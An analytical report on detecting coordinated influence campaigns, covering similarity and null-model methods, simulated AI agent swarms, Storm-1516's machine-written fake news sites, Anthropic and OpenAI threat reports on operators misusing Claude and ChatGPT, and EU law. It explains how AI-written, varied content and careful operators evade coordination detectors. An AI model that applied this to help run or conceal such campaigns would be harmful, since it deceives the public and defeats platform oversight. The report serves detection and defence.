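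Many methods for finding coordinated accounts follow the procedure that Pacheco, Hui and colleagues set out in *Uncovering Coordinated Networks on Social Media* (2020). An investigator first chooses a trace, which is something accounts might share, such as links, wording, pictures or posting times. She then measures how similar each pair of accounts is, keeps the pairs that are too similar to be explained by chance, and looks for clusters among them. She doesn't need labelled examples, but must guess how the accounts are cooperating. In their case studies, the researchers found Twitter accounts that took turns using the same username, circulated slightly altered copies of the same protest pictures, or promoted a cryptocurrency during the same half-hour periods.

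### A toy example with four accounts

Suppose Alan, Bea, Carl and Dora post links on a shopping forum.

| Link | Alan | Bea | Carl | Dora | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kettle sale | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | 0.69 |
| Blog in praise of steel | Yes | Yes | – | – | 1.10 |
| Scare story about plastic | Yes | Yes | – | – | 1.10 |
| Gardening page | – | Yes | – | – | 1.61 |
| Cake recipe | – | – | Yes | – | 1.61 |
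| Football report | – | – | – | Yes | 1.61 |

Rare links get more weight, because two people who share an obscure page have more in common than two who share a popular one. The weight is ln(1 + N/n), where N is the number of accounts and n is the number that shared the link. If nobody posts a link twice, the usual measure of similarity (the cosine) is:

similarity = sum of the squared weights of the links both accounts shared / (length of the first account × length of the second)

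An account's length is the square root of the sum of the squared weights of all its links. Alan and Bea's similarity is 2.89 / (1.70 × 2.34), or 0.73. Carl and Dora, who have only the sale in common, have a similarity of 0.16. Their similarity would be 0.50 if all links had equal weight.

To judge whether 0.73 is too high for chance, the investigator can randomly reassign the links among the accounts, keeping each account's number of posts and each link's number of appearances the same. Alan and Bea would both end up with the steel blog and the scare story in only 3.6% of these shuffles. But there are six possible pairs of accounts, and at least one pair would share both links in 7.5% of shuffles, so eleven posts are too few to accuse anyone.

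If she had more posts and kept the link between Alan and Bea, the two would form a cluster. If a fifth account also matched Bea, all three would usually count as one cluster, even if the fifth account had nothing in common with Alan.

### Allowing for busy accounts and popular links

Silva, Pote and colleagues (2026), in *A null model to detect coordinated online behavior*, use an approximate version of this shuffle on real campaigns. For each pair of accounts, they generate 100,000 random similarities for accounts that are equally active, then calculate:

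p = (1 + number of random similarities at least as high as the real one) / (1 + 100,000)

Busy accounts overlap a lot by chance. The typical chance similarity was about 0.2 for two accounts that each used hashtags 10 times, and above 0.9 for two that each used them 500 times. In data from a Cuban operation, two pairs of accounts each had a similarity of about 0.74. The quieter pair had a p-value below 0.01, while the busier pair had a p-value above 0.9, meaning most random pairs would have been more alike. An investigator who flagged every similarity above 0.7 would have flagged both pairs.

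The researchers calculate p separately for retweets, hashtags and links, then multiply the results, so that several mildly suspicious similarities can combine into a stronger signal. The best-performing version also multiplies across all of an account's partners. The products are useful for ranking accounts but aren't real probabilities, because neither the traces nor the partners are independent.

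The test covered nine operations that platforms had already identified, mixed with other accounts posting about similar topics. The AUC averaged about 0.75 but ranged from 1.0 for a Venezuelan operation to 0.34 for an Iranian one. In the Iranian case, the other accounts tended to look more coordinated than the operation's accounts did.

These figures cover only accounts with enough activity to compare, meaning at least 10 posts with the relevant trace. About half of the 9,822 known operation accounts didn't qualify. The analysis would also exclude three hundred people like Ruth who each posted one review.

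### Fans, activists and breaking news

Shuffling controls for busy accounts and popular links, but not for shared interests. Two steel-kettle enthusiasts who have never met might well read and share the same obscure blogs. *Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior and Information Spreading on Twitter* (2025) treats coordination, inauthenticity and harm as separate properties, and reports that researchers have had only limited success in distinguishing authentic from inauthentic coordination.

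Methods that look for coordinated accounts can also flag activists who coordinate openly. On one day in October 2018, the largest cluster that Pacheco and colleagues found contained 404 accounts that used an app called Backfire Trump to tweet for stricter gun control. Share buttons on news websites cause a similar problem, because everyone who clicks one posts the same text.

Elmas, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Israel-Hamas War on X*, show how common such groups can be. They analysed 4.5 million tweets, mostly from the first ten weeks of the war in 2023, and kept only the most similar 0.001% of account pairs. This left 11 groups with about 540 accounts. One group had copied a call for restraint from a campaign that a Quaker lobbying organisation had published under its own name.

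The team then looked for misleading claims in the posts each group had shared most, 191 in total. GPT-5.2 flagged 12 posts, and a researcher confirmed them. These were concentrated in three groups. Most of the other groups were engaged in advocacy, religious solidarity or humanitarian appeals. Nobody manually checked the 179 posts that GPT-5.2 passed, so the true number of misleading posts could be higher. Even so, a platform that suspended all 11 groups would have silenced many people for campaigning.

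Fans and breaking news can produce the same patterns as an organised campaign. *Amplification to Synthesis* (Cho and Yoon, 2026) compares posts by Russian trolls during a 2016 presidential debate with posts from the evening of a 2024 debate. The 2016 posts were often exact copies, while the 2024 posts included a cluster of 1,372 that discussed Taylor Swift's endorsement of Kamala Harris in very different words. Cho and Yoon consider this and other differences consistent with the use of generative AI. But their 2024 data came from general election discussion, not from a known campaign, and fans reacting to the same news would also use different words.

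Specialists can look coordinated too. In *Detecting Synthetic Political Narratives in Cross-Platform Social Media Discourse* (2026), the Reddit forum r/CredibleDefense scored high for similarity of meaning simply because its members use the same military vocabulary.

An investigator can reduce these errors by requiring accounts to share several traces at once, such as the same hashtags in the same order on the same day. Pacheco and colleagues also recommend that a person inspect every suspicious cluster, because the method cannot show why the accounts behave alike.

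### What swarms of AI agents might change

An AI agent is a system that can plan and act with little supervision. In *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, a policy article published in *Science* in January 2026, Schroeder, Cha and colleagues define a malicious swarm as a set of AI-controlled agents that keep lasting identities and memories, pursue a shared goal in varied ways, adapt to people's responses, and can work across platforms with minimal human oversight. They expect varied, human-like accounts to get past older detectors that look for synchronised behaviour.

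This is a forecast, and they say swarms' ultimate impact isn't predetermined. They also note that just 1% of users saw 70% of the content from Russia's human-run 2016 Twitter operation, and that researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout.

The article proposes several defences:

- Platforms would continuously search for unusual coordination, and outsiders would audit the results.
- Researchers would test detectors on simulated swarms.
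- Users could turn on "AI shields" that label or hide posts from likely swarms.
- Stronger identity checks would make fake accounts more expensive, while still letting verified people post anonymously.
- An international network of observatories would share evidence.
- Platforms would stop paying for views and clicks that swarms generate.

Schroeder and colleagues acknowledge problems with most of these. Attackers could imitate grassroots movements, or file false reports to make the shields hide their opponents. Identity checks could exclude the millions of people without papers and endanger dissidents. The stated aim is to make manipulation more expensive and riskier, which is more realistic than stopping it altogether.

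### Whether AI agents still leave traces

Orlando, Saeedi and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents*, simulated a social network of 50 agents that all ran on the same Llama model. Ten had instructions to promote a political candidate and spread a hashtag, while the other 40 played ordinary users. In one version, the campaign agents knew only their goal. In another, they also knew who their teammates were, and in a third they held regular planning sessions.

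| | Ordinary agents | Goal only | Knew teammates | Planned together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity of posts | 0.61–0.63 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| Overlap in what they re-shared | 0.11 | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.35 |

The campaign agents were much more alike than the ordinary ones, even when they didn't know who their teammates were. Some similarity was to be expected, because all ten had the same orders, while the ordinary agents had different personalities and half of them opposed the campaign's politics. The campaign agents' goal also gave them no reason to avoid notice. The experiment shows that agents with a shared goal can coordinate without a plan, but agents trying to hide might leave less obvious traces.

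*TeleTwin* (Antonakaki and Ioannidis, 2026) mixed fictional campaigns written by a language model with real messages from up to 195 Telegram channels (feeds that broadcast to subscribers), many of them about the conflicts in Gaza and Iran. The campaigns were added only to the study's data files, not posted to Telegram. Detectors that looked for identical text, shared links or simultaneous posting each worked only on campaigns that left that trace.

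Another detector used embeddings to compare what messages meant, even when one was in English and the other in Russian. For each pair of channels, it counted the pairs of messages with nearly the same meaning that appeared within six hours of each other, then corrected for how much the channels posted:

strength of link = matching message pairs / √(posts by first channel × posts by second channel)

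A channel's score was the sum of its five strongest links. For campaigns that pushed their message often, the AUC was 1.00, even when half the channels wrote in Russian. For two campaigns that pushed theirs less often, the AUCs were 0.94 and 0.87, but an analyst who checked the ten highest-scoring channels would have found, on average, no more than one that belonged to the campaign.

The mistakes also affected some groups of channels more than others. To catch 80% of the channels in the hardest campaign, the detector had to flag about 17% of the real ones, including roughly 30% of "alternative geopolitics" channels but only 2% of Palestinian and Arab channels and none of the eight Israeli ones. A simpler detector that compared wording had a different bias and flagged 62.5% of the Israeli channels during the first two weeks of the Iran–Israel war. Both detectors tended to flag channels that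 relay the same sources as one another, so a platform that relied on either could punish one political side more than another.

Antonakaki and Ioannidis also built a simulated Telegram in which a language model wrote the ordinary channels' posts too. The meaning-based detector's AUC fell to about 0.6 on it. The simulated ordinary channels were so repetitive that their typical score was about 40 times that of real channels, so the campaigns no longer stood out. This is a problem for the proposal to test detectors on simulated swarms, because an unrealistic background can make a useful detector appear to fail. Detection could also get harder on real platforms if honest users let chatbots write more of their posts.

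In some of these simulations, ordinary channels began to repeat the campaign's claims in their own words, and the detector then flagged many of them as part of the campaign. A detector that uses only content can't easily distinguish a campaign from the people it has persuaded.

AI agents on live networks have left some obvious traces. *An Empirical Study of Collective Behaviors and Social Dynamics* (2026) found that posts on a social network made up entirely of AI agents became easier to identify as machine-written over time, perhaps because the agents reinforced one another's style. On Moltbook, another network for AI agents, *The Moltbook Illusion* (2026) reports that four accounts wrote 32.4% of the 405,707 comments in the first period studied. We can learn little from either result about agents that are trying to pass for people.

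### Accounts on X, according to a vendor

Two Six Technologies' *More Sophistication, Less Slop* tracks pro-Russian and pro-Chinese accounts on X from 2024 to 2026. The company trained models to find accounts that were automated or misrepresented who ran them, and found between 5,000 and 11,000 active ones for each country in each year, with no major increase. Over the period, the accounts halved their number of posts, posted more slowly and used more pictures. More of the pro-Russian accounts also went quiet for a long stretch each day, as people do when they sleep. The company concludes that the operators are probably using AI to improve their content rather than produce more of it.

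This evidence comes from a vendor whose products address this sort of problem, and the full method is available only on request. The models had an average detection rate of 83% and an average precision of 86%, so about one flagged account in seven was a mistake. The company excluded accounts that never mention Russia, China or Ukraine, as well as accounts created to spread a single story. X may have removed the accounts that posted fastest, which could also explain the slower posting.

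Most of these accounts had little influence, typically getting one like, share or other response for every 3 to 50 posts. In 2026, only 10% of the network's posts contained original content, and a small group of popular accounts supplied much of what the others spread. Coordination detectors are good at finding such re-sharing. Elmas and colleagues likewise found only mass retweeting and copied text in their 11 groups. Real campaigns may still be much cruder than the swarms in the *Science* article, but crude campaigns are the easiest to find, so neither study can rule out better-hidden ones.

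### The text of Storm-1516's fake news sites

A campaign's own texts can reveal how its operators worked. *Propaganda Forensics* examines Storm-1516, the Russia-linked operation that researchers also connected to the Talarico video. VIGINUM, the French agency that monitors foreign digital interference, and Insikt Group, a private research team, had already exposed the operation's network of fake French news sites. The study therefore doesn't show how to find an unknown campaign.

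The researchers collected 2,646 articles from 84 of the sites, covering December 2024 to December 2025, and compared them with 2,385 articles on similar subjects from the French press group SIPA Ouest-France. They used an LLM to look for traces of the writing process and found some in 238 articles on 50 sites. In 115 articles, the model that wrote the text had commented on its task. In another 81, mostly on one site, it had adopted a persona, such as an expert with 30 years' experience. The remaining 42 contained stray English.

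One article opened with the model's ten-point checklist of what it had done, including removing the names of other media, condemning Emmanuel Macron and Volodymyr Zelensky, and writing positively about Vladimir Putin. This is very direct evidence of a hidden objective. The figure of 50 sites is less solid, because nobody compared the LLM's findings with human judgments, and a few words of English are much weaker evidence than a checklist.

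The articles as a whole fit the checklist fairly well.

| Measure | Storm-1516 | French press |
|---|---|---|
| Quotation score (share of sentences that contain a quotation) | 0.11 | 0.32 |
| Objectivity score (balance of factual markers, such as names and dates, against subjective words) | 0.55 | 0.74 |
| Articles that share over half their sentences with another article | About 10% | 2.5% |

The fake news was also more negative, and one sentiment model scored it as increasingly negative towards the end of an article. But the study compares machine-written propaganda from fake outlets with human journalism from real ones, so it doesn't isolate the effect of AI authorship. A human propagandist might quote just as few people, so a low quotation score is not evidence of AI.

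Insikt Group had attributed the articles to Meta's Llama 3 models. The researchers checked this by running RAIDAR, the rewriting test, with seven candidate models. All three suspected Llama 3 versions changed the fake news less than the real news, as expected if they had written it. But so did Zephyr and the model it is based on, Mistral, which nobody had suspected and which showed the largest difference. Gemma showed the opposite pattern, and Qwen showed no clear difference. The test supports the attribution to Llama 3 but can't confirm it, because the operators may have used Mistral as well, or the two families may edit text in similar ways.

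### What a careful operator would still leave

The leaked instructions and stray English survived because nobody read the articles properly before publishing them, and the same is probably true of much of the repeated text. Such mistakes are strong evidence, because an honest newspaper has no reason to publish a checklist about condemning Macron. Their absence means very little, since the LLM found no leaks on 34 of the campaign's 84 sites.

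Other traces come from the campaign's purpose, so even a careful operator would leave them. An operation trying to turn readers against Macron and Zelensky has to keep criticising them, and that slant shows up across hundreds of articles even if each one looks professional. It also has to hide where its stories came from. If it leaves sources out, the articles contain few quotations, and if it invents sources, a fact-checker can contact the people it claims to quote. A model's writing habits are another trace that doesn't depend on carelessness, although the results for Mistral show that they may reveal little about which model was used.

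These traces are weaker evidence than a leaked checklist because honest publishers can leave them too. A real newspaper may oppose Macron, quote few people and use Mistral to edit its articles. To tell a campaign site from a real newspaper, an investigator would need to know who registered the site and who paid for it.

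## What AI companies, platforms and outside researchers can see

An investigator who suspects a news site can read its articles and look up its domain's registration date, but can't read the instructions used to generate the articles. If the operators used a commercial chatbot, the company that runs it may be able to read those instructions.

### One campaign from three sides

Suppose the kettle manufacturer has a chatbot write fifty reviews in fifty different voices, then pays fifty people like Ruth to post one each.

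| | Can usually see | Usually can't see |
|---|---|---|
| AI company | Requests, drafts and revisions, and the user's account and connection | Who posted the reviews and who read them |
| Shopping website | Accounts, logins, posting times and views | Who wrote the reviews and what they asked for |
| Outside researcher | Published reviews, names and dates, and public records | Drafts, logins and private messages |

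The AI company and the platform can each find an innocent explanation for what they see. A developer testing a new website might also ask the AI for fifty sample reviews, and most real customers on the platform post only once. Suppose one in a thousand batches of fifty reviews belongs to a hidden campaign. If campaigns are 50 times as likely as honest users to make such a request, the request raises the probability of a campaign to about 5%. If fifty new accounts in a week are 40 times as likely with a campaign as without one, that evidence alone raises the probability to about 4%. The two pieces of evidence together are 2,000 times as likely with a campaign as without one, which raises the probability to about 67%.

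This calculation assumes the two pieces of evidence are independent, but an agency that writes openly labelled advertisements for many new shops might produce both for the same harmless reason. A direct match is better evidence. The company and the website would have little need for the calculation if they compared texts and found the chatbot's drafts under fifty customers' names.

### What operators tell a chatbot

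Anthropic's September 2026 threat report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, describes nine influence operations that used the company's model Claude. Anthropic stopped them between December 2025 and August 2026. The operators included Russian state media staff, Iranian propaganda institutions, an exiled Iranian opposition movement, commercial firms and one person working alone in rural Bangladesh.

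Operators in several cases asked Claude to remove signs of automated writing, or to remove the names of state media from material so that it would pass as independent reporting. The second request is stronger evidence of manipulation, because many honest people want a chatbot's prose to sound less robotic, but a newspaper has little reason to hide that a story came from the Russian outlet Sputnik. One fake outlet, "Malaysia Pulse", republished Russian and Chinese state-aligned material with the names of its sources removed. Anthropic linked the outlet to a technology company in Istanbul that sold election manipulation as a service and managed about a thousand fake accounts on X.

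Some operators also told Claude things they would never have published. The Bangladeshi operator ran a program called "fake_news_3.py" and wrote that "no one knows the news is fake". The Iranian operators concealed their location to access Claude, then repeatedly named their institutions and roles in conversation. The operators stated objectives that methods working from published text have to infer.

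Anthropic acknowledges that it can't see an operation directly once it goes live, and that it then relies on public reporting, open-source research and data from other companies. The company matched one of Claude's drafts to a Telegram post with about 2,000 views and confirmed that other material reached Russian television or radio. It couldn't tell what share of the outlets' output had passed through Claude.

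Two of the nine investigations began with outside tips. All Eyes on Wagner, a project that tracks the Russian mercenary group, pointed Anthropic towards a Russian operator working with a radio station in the Central African Republic. OpenAI received the other tip, about a Kenyan operator who had returned to OpenAI's service after earlier misuse. Leads also come from platforms. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes an investigation of Cambodian scammers that began with information from WhatsApp.

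### The LKM Company network

In one of the nine cases, Anthropic traced a Claude account to LKM Company, a digital advertising agency in France. The agency's network had about 70 fake news websites, each with a matching account on X, and more than 250 other X accounts that commented on the stories. The sites published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages, for readers on six continents.

Claude wrote some articles from scratch and rewrote others from real journalism. It gave the same story opposite political slants for different audiences, added politics to stories that had none, and moved stories to unrelated countries without their original context. The articles carried the names of journalists who didn't exist. A reader of only one site would have seen what looked like a small local newsroom.

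The network was much easier to recognise from its technical records. Someone registered the websites' addresses from France within ten weeks in mid-2025, and all the sites ran on shared infrastructure linked to one operator. Most of the fake accounts dated from June and July 2025, and many had AI-generated profile photos. On September 11, 2025, the websites published almost identical articles about the conflict between Rwanda and the Democratic Republic of Congo within three minutes of one another, with the tone adjusted for each region.

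An outside researcher could have found most of this without seeing any prompts, but only after working out which 70 websites to compare. The Claude account's activity showed that the sites were connected, and it included the instructions to slant the stories.

Who paid for the network is still unclear. Its politics varied from place to place, which suggests a business serving various clients. Anthropic suspects that one or more of them had a stake in the Congolese conflict, because the articles on it usually supported the Congolese government and most of the early followers were fake personas tied to that country. Anthropic couldn't confirm any client and found no evidence that a government directed the work. Only 318 of the network's articles, under 4%, were about the country, so such a client, if there was one, can't explain the whole network.

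Most of the articles drew little visible engagement. Anthropic says it disrupted the network early, before it could build a real audience. But the sites were already publishing in September 2025, and its report covers only operations stopped from December onwards. The network therefore had at least eleven weeks to find readers. Weak content or poor distribution may explain the low engagement better than the ban does.

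### How far an operation spreads

Anthropic and OpenAI both rate influence operations on the Breakout Scale, which Nimmo (2020) designed for investigators who can't measure changes in opinion while a campaign is running. Investigators often don't know what the operators want, either. In 2016, Russian operators secretly organised two opposing rallies in Houston. Fewer than a dozen people came to one and about 60 to the other, and nobody was hurt. Nobody can say whether the operators succeeded without knowing whether they wanted a crowd, a fight or just a photograph.

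The scale therefore measures how far a campaign's content travels from the communities where the operators first posted it.

| Category | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| One | One platform, with no spread beyond the original community | Kenyan posts praising the energy minister |
| Two | Spread between communities on one platform, or several platforms with no spread | LKM Company |
| Three | Spread to new communities on several platforms | Pizzagate, a conspiracy theory, before the press reported it |
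| Four | Mainstream media pick up the content | A false Iranian story about Qatar that Reuters briefly reported |
| Five | Celebrities, politicians or other prominent people amplify it | A WikiLeaks offer to host emails that Russian hackers stole from the Democratic Party |
| Six | It leads to a policy response or other concrete action, or calls for violence | The resignations of party officials after the release of those emails |

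A rating describes an operation at one moment, and it can later rise or fall. It also doesn't measure whether anyone believed the content. A politician, for example, might repeat a false story in order to reject it.

Companies don't always apply the definitions strictly. Anthropic put the Bangladeshi operation in Category Three because matching videos appeared on several platforms, but it found no evidence that they reached a wider audience. That is Category Two by Nimmo's definition. Comparing ratings from different investigators is therefore risky, especially when they can see only part of the audience.

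Some operations don't need a large audience. *Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* argues that the scale suits campaigns that try to go viral, and proposes also measuring how operators build relationships and join communities. In one of Anthropic's cases, operators linked to the exiled Iranian opposition group MEK had an AI agent study about 8,400 Telegram posts by a real activist, then impersonate him in live conversations with his contacts. The operation rated only Category Two, although for the people who thought they were talking to a friend, it was far more serious than an article on a website that nobody visits.

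### A think tank, a research centre and seven journalists

An AI company can learn about an operation from a small part of it. OpenAI says the operators of the "International Burke Institute", described in the first section, used ChatGPT for promotional posts but not for the website's articles or its "sovereignty index", which favoured Russia. The posts led its investigators to the website.

Alongside the copied research, they found an article about Germany's "Svetofor coalition". "Svetofor" is Russian for traffic light, and Germans call an alliance of their red, yellow and green parties a traffic-light coalition. The phrase probably came from a machine translation of a Russian or other Slavic text. The clue was on a public page, but few readers would have had reason to look for it.

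Outsiders could also check other parts of the story. Brandt reports in *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations* that the website listed at least three current or former experts from the Council on Foreign Relations, none of whom had heard of the institute. The Jerusalem Post reports that the institute strongly rejects the allegations. OpenAI says a few real people in Israel may have represented the institute, but it can't determine their relationship with the operators in Russia. Anyone can compare the copied articles with the originals, but the public can't verify what OpenAI says about the Russian prompts.

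The posts got few views, although the operation's Telegram channels generally had 10,000 to 20,000 followers each. OpenAI placed the operation at the lower end of Category Three.

OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published in October 2026, describes two later operations, a Russian campaign in Latin America and an Iranian one that used invented journalists. *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks to influence Western* (Johnson, 2026) reports that OpenAI rated the two campaigns 4 and 5, the first time the company had reported operations it considers high-impact.

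The Russian operators controlled a "Social Research Center" through a fabricated identity. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that they recruited local people to do research, apparently without telling them who was behind it. These employees seem to have produced much of the centre's published work themselves, in good faith, so talking to them might have revealed nothing suspicious.

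The operators used ChatGPT to create some fake leaked documents, but mainly to write reports for their superiors. In one report, described in NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026), they said they had impersonated a regional education authority in Peru and tricked schools into holding events about Ukraine. The events featured Stepan Bandera, a Ukrainian nationalist leader whose movement sided with the Nazis and killed Poles and Jews. A Peruvian outlet confirmed that one event took place. After a Polish news report about it, a far-right Polish member of the European Parliament suggested barring Bandera's supporters from entry. This public response is presumably why the campaign received the higher rating.

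Internal reports like these can expose a campaign, but employees exaggerate in them to please their bosses. NPR reports that the Russian operators took credit for some events they had nothing to do with. An AI company that believed everything in its users' conversations would overestimate a campaign's influence, so it needs outside evidence such as the Peruvian news story.

The Iranian operators instead pitched articles to real publications under seven false names. Antoniuk reports that about a dozen outlets published or republished nearly 100 of these articles between July 2025 and October 2026. One outlet had almost two million Facebook followers. The operators also generated batches of social media comments, which attracted little attention. They had more success when they relied on an audience someone else had built, as the Russian campaigns described earlier also did.

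### What an AI company misses

The most obvious gap is that AI companies can't see requests to a model running on the manipulator's own computer. The articles on Storm-1516's fake French news sites may well have come from such a model, since investigators attributed them to Meta's openly available Llama 3. AI companies can't stop this use by banning an account, and detection has to rely on the published text and the accounts and websites that publish it.

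Operators can also divide their work between several companies' AI tools. OpenAI's *Operation “Stop News”* (2025) describes a Russian operation that made videos with other companies' tools. The Bangladeshi operator had Claude write 1,500 image descriptions, which he probably gave to another model because Claude couldn't produce pictures. Each company may see only a part of the campaign that looks harmless.

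Two companies may each see only part of the same organisation's activity. Anthropic linked the operator in the Central African Republic to Politology, a successor to the Wagner Group's influence branch. OpenAI found signs that the Latin American campaign was also connected to Politology. If both are right, Politology used at least two AI providers on two continents, and a shared list of names and websites would be more useful than either company's own records.

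The hardest requests to judge look like ordinary editing. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes a grey zone of requests, such as translations, that can be innocent or abusive depending on the context. The Iranian operators asked ChatGPT to improve long articles. An honest Iranian journalist who writes English as a second language might make the same request, and a reader may not be able to tell from the article that its author doesn't exist. The Kenyan operator used one template for both political posts and retail advertising, so even someone with a full record of his requests couldn't cleanly separate the two jobs.

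Iterative refinement is a further problem because the AI company sees the drafts but not necessarily how well each one worked. The kettle manufacturer's requests for rounds of forty reviews would look like any advertiser's, and the sales figures it used to choose which reviews to keep are in its own spreadsheet. Anthropic's accounts of its nine cases describe a lot of rewriting, but none describes operators who tested versions on an audience and kept the most effective ones. Perhaps few campaigns work this way yet, or perhaps they test versions where Anthropic can't see.

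### The privacy cost of looking

AI companies can find these operations because they can search what their users type. But people also tell chatbots about their illnesses, marriages and plans to resign, and a journalist may paste in notes that identify a source. A system that looks for propagandists has to process some of this material too.

False suspicion would fall most heavily on people with good reasons to behave unusually. Anthropic blocks access to Claude from Iran, so a dissident there needs to hide her location, as a state propagandist does. A trade union that asks for fifty versions of a post for its members might look a lot like the Kenyan operator, who ordered posts in batches of exactly fifty. The company can't tell from the request that the union's members really hold the opinion.

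How companies share the information matters as much as who reads it. Anthropic says it shares intelligence with authorities and industry partners where appropriate. Sharing the addresses of 70 fake news sites does little harm to anyone's privacy, but naming users who criticised a government could do a lot. The same threat report describes Chinese and Iranian state bodies that used Claude to help monitor dissidents.

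Monitoring does have benefits, however. Only the AI company could have known that the Bangladeshi operator called his own stories fake. European regulators also accept some monitoring. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the EU's AI Office has explained how analysing a model's use can form part of the safety checks after its release.

A reasonable compromise would let software search for patterns across many requests, and let a person read conversations only when several signals point to the same account. Companies could then share published texts, websites and account names, but keep the conversations private unless the law requires them to disclose more. Users who lose their accounts should be told why and be able to appeal. This approach would catch fewer operations than reading every conversation, but reading them all would burden honest users most, because a careful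 manipulator can move to a private model.

### What EU law bans and what it reveals

The EU's AI Act tackles the problem with a ban and a duty to mark AI content, and the EU's Digital Services Act adds a right of access to platforms' data.

| Provision | Status in December 2026 | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 5 | In application since February 2025 | No one may sell or use AI systems that manipulate people in certain harmful ways |
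| AI Act, Article 50 | In application since August 2026, with a later date reported for some marking duties | Companies must disclose certain uses of AI and mark generated content |
| Digital Services Act, Article 40 | Access to non-public data open to approved researchers since October 2025 | Very large platforms and search engines must give researchers certain data |

Article 5 bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The ban applies only if the technique materially distorts people's behaviour, or is meant to, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The technique must also lead them to a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made, and that decision must cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to. A related ban covers systems that exploit people's age, disability or social or economic situation.

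Article 5's ban almost certainly wouldn't cover Ruth's review, because buying a decent kettle isn't a significant harm. Even in a serious case, a regulator would need evidence of what people would have decided without the manipulation, which an experiment gets from a control group. Article 5 doesn't require anyone to run a manipulation detector, and the error rates of current detectors would make it hard to enforce the ban with one. It is also unclear how far the ban applies to someone who uses an ordinary chatbot to write propaganda, since it concerns systems that use the banned techniques.

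The Digital Omnibus, a 2026 revision of the Act, delayed some duties. ALFIE's *EU AI Act implementation* explains that it also extended the restrictions on harmful uses to cover intimate deepfakes made without consent and AI-generated child sexual abuse material. These additions don't address political or commercial manipulation.

Article 50 requires that people be able to tell when they are talking to an AI system, unless it is obvious. Companies that provide AI systems for generating text, images, audio or video must mark the output in a form that machines can detect, as far as technically feasible. Anyone who publishes a deepfake must disclose it. The same rule applies to AI-generated text published to inform the public about matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it.

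*EU AI Act Article 50 transparency rules enter force* (Daws, 2026) dates the start of these duties to August 2026, while BriefTea's *EU forces AI firms to label synthetic content from today* dates the start of the marking duty to December 2. Both dates can be right if December 2 is the end of a grace period for generators already on the market in August. The European Commission had proposed such a grace period when it drafted the revision.

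The marking duty doesn't apply to tools that only assist with standard editing or don't substantially change what the user wrote, so some of the Iranian journalists' polished articles might go unmarked. A real publication that reviewed such an article and took responsibility for it wouldn't have to label it either. LKM Company would have had a harder time claiming an exception for its websites, but it invented reporters, so it probably wouldn't have labeled the text voluntarily. A mark that Claude or ChatGPT adds automatically would help more, but it would only establish the text's origin.

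Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act gives outside researchers access to some of the data platforms hold. It applies to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Researchers who want non-public data apply through a national regulator. They must be independent of commercial interests, protect the data, and study either risks to society, such as threats to elections, or the measures platforms take against those risks. A wider group of researchers, including some at non-profit organisations, can request data that is already public on the platform. In December 2025, the European Commission fined X €120 million for several breaches of the Act, including obstructing researchers' access to public data.

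This right doesn't extend to an AI company's records of prompts just because its model wrote the posts. A researcher who wanted to check OpenAI's account of the Burke Institute could ask LinkedIn, Facebook and X for data on how the posts spread, but would still need OpenAI's cooperation to see the operators' prompts.

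## Estimating how much manipulation goes unseen

A researcher who obtained the Burke Institute prompts would still be studying a campaign that OpenAI had caught. Almost all public evidence about influence operations likewise comes from campaigns that were caught. Careless campaigns are easier to catch, so the known ones are a poor guide to the rest.

Suppose 100 campaigns are running, half of them sloppy and half careful. Investigators find 80% of the sloppy ones and 4% of the careful ones. That gives them 42 known campaigns, 40 of them sloppy, so they might report that 95% of campaigns are sloppy. Their records would look almost the same if there were no careful campaigns.

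### The sceptical case

*Cheap Tricks*, a report from the network-analysis company Graphika (Sadek and Fulde-Hardy, 2025), concludes that AI has made influence operations faster and larger but hardly any better. The campaigns it reviews are full of poor grammar, broken text and stiff synthetic newsreaders. Falsos Amigos, a network very likely based in China, republished articles from the state broadcaster CGTN on 11 websites but left CGTN's logo on some pictures. CopyCop, a Russia-linked operation that set up more than 200 websites in 2025, sometimes published its AI prompts by mistake. Judging by public engagement figures, these campaigns reached few ordinary people.

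Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, looks for effects of AI persuasion on voters. American campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements before the November 2026 midterm elections. Republicans spent about 90% of this, yet polls in key races underestimated the Democrats by about four points. One campaign had a chatbot text voters, and 1.7% of them replied. Only 10% to 20% of those who replied kept talking to it for an hour or more, or 17 to 34 of every 10,000 voters texted.

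This fits Simon's view that getting people's attention is harder than persuading them. Simon cites an estimate by Chen and colleagues that a language model can persuade a voter for $48 to $75, including the cost of reaching people, compared with $100 for traditional methods. That saving is useful for a campaign but not revolutionary.

In *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, Linch's (2026) best guess is that current AI is somewhere between an ordinary person and an ordinary professional at persuasion, broadly defined to include deception and building relationships. AI does very well in experiments, but its visible impact elsewhere seems much smaller, and Linch gives more weight to that smaller impact.

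The point about attention is the most convincing, because hidden campaigns need an audience too. The election results are weaker evidence. Polls can be wrong by four points for many reasons, and an error of that size could easily mask a one-point gain from AI. If the advertisements won people over early, the final polls would already have counted them. Openly partisan advertising is also poor evidence about messages that hide their source. Tadepalli's evidence on foreign operations comes from OpenAI's first report, in which no campaign scored above 2 on the Breakout Scale. But only a month before Tadepalli wrote, OpenAI had rated two campaigns at 4 and 5.

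### What successful concealment would look like

Sadek and Fulde-Hardy note that the websites and accounts behind the crude campaigns they describe make the deception easy for researchers to identify. A campaign without those flaws would be less likely to appear in their report, so the report doesn't rule out the existence of better campaigns.

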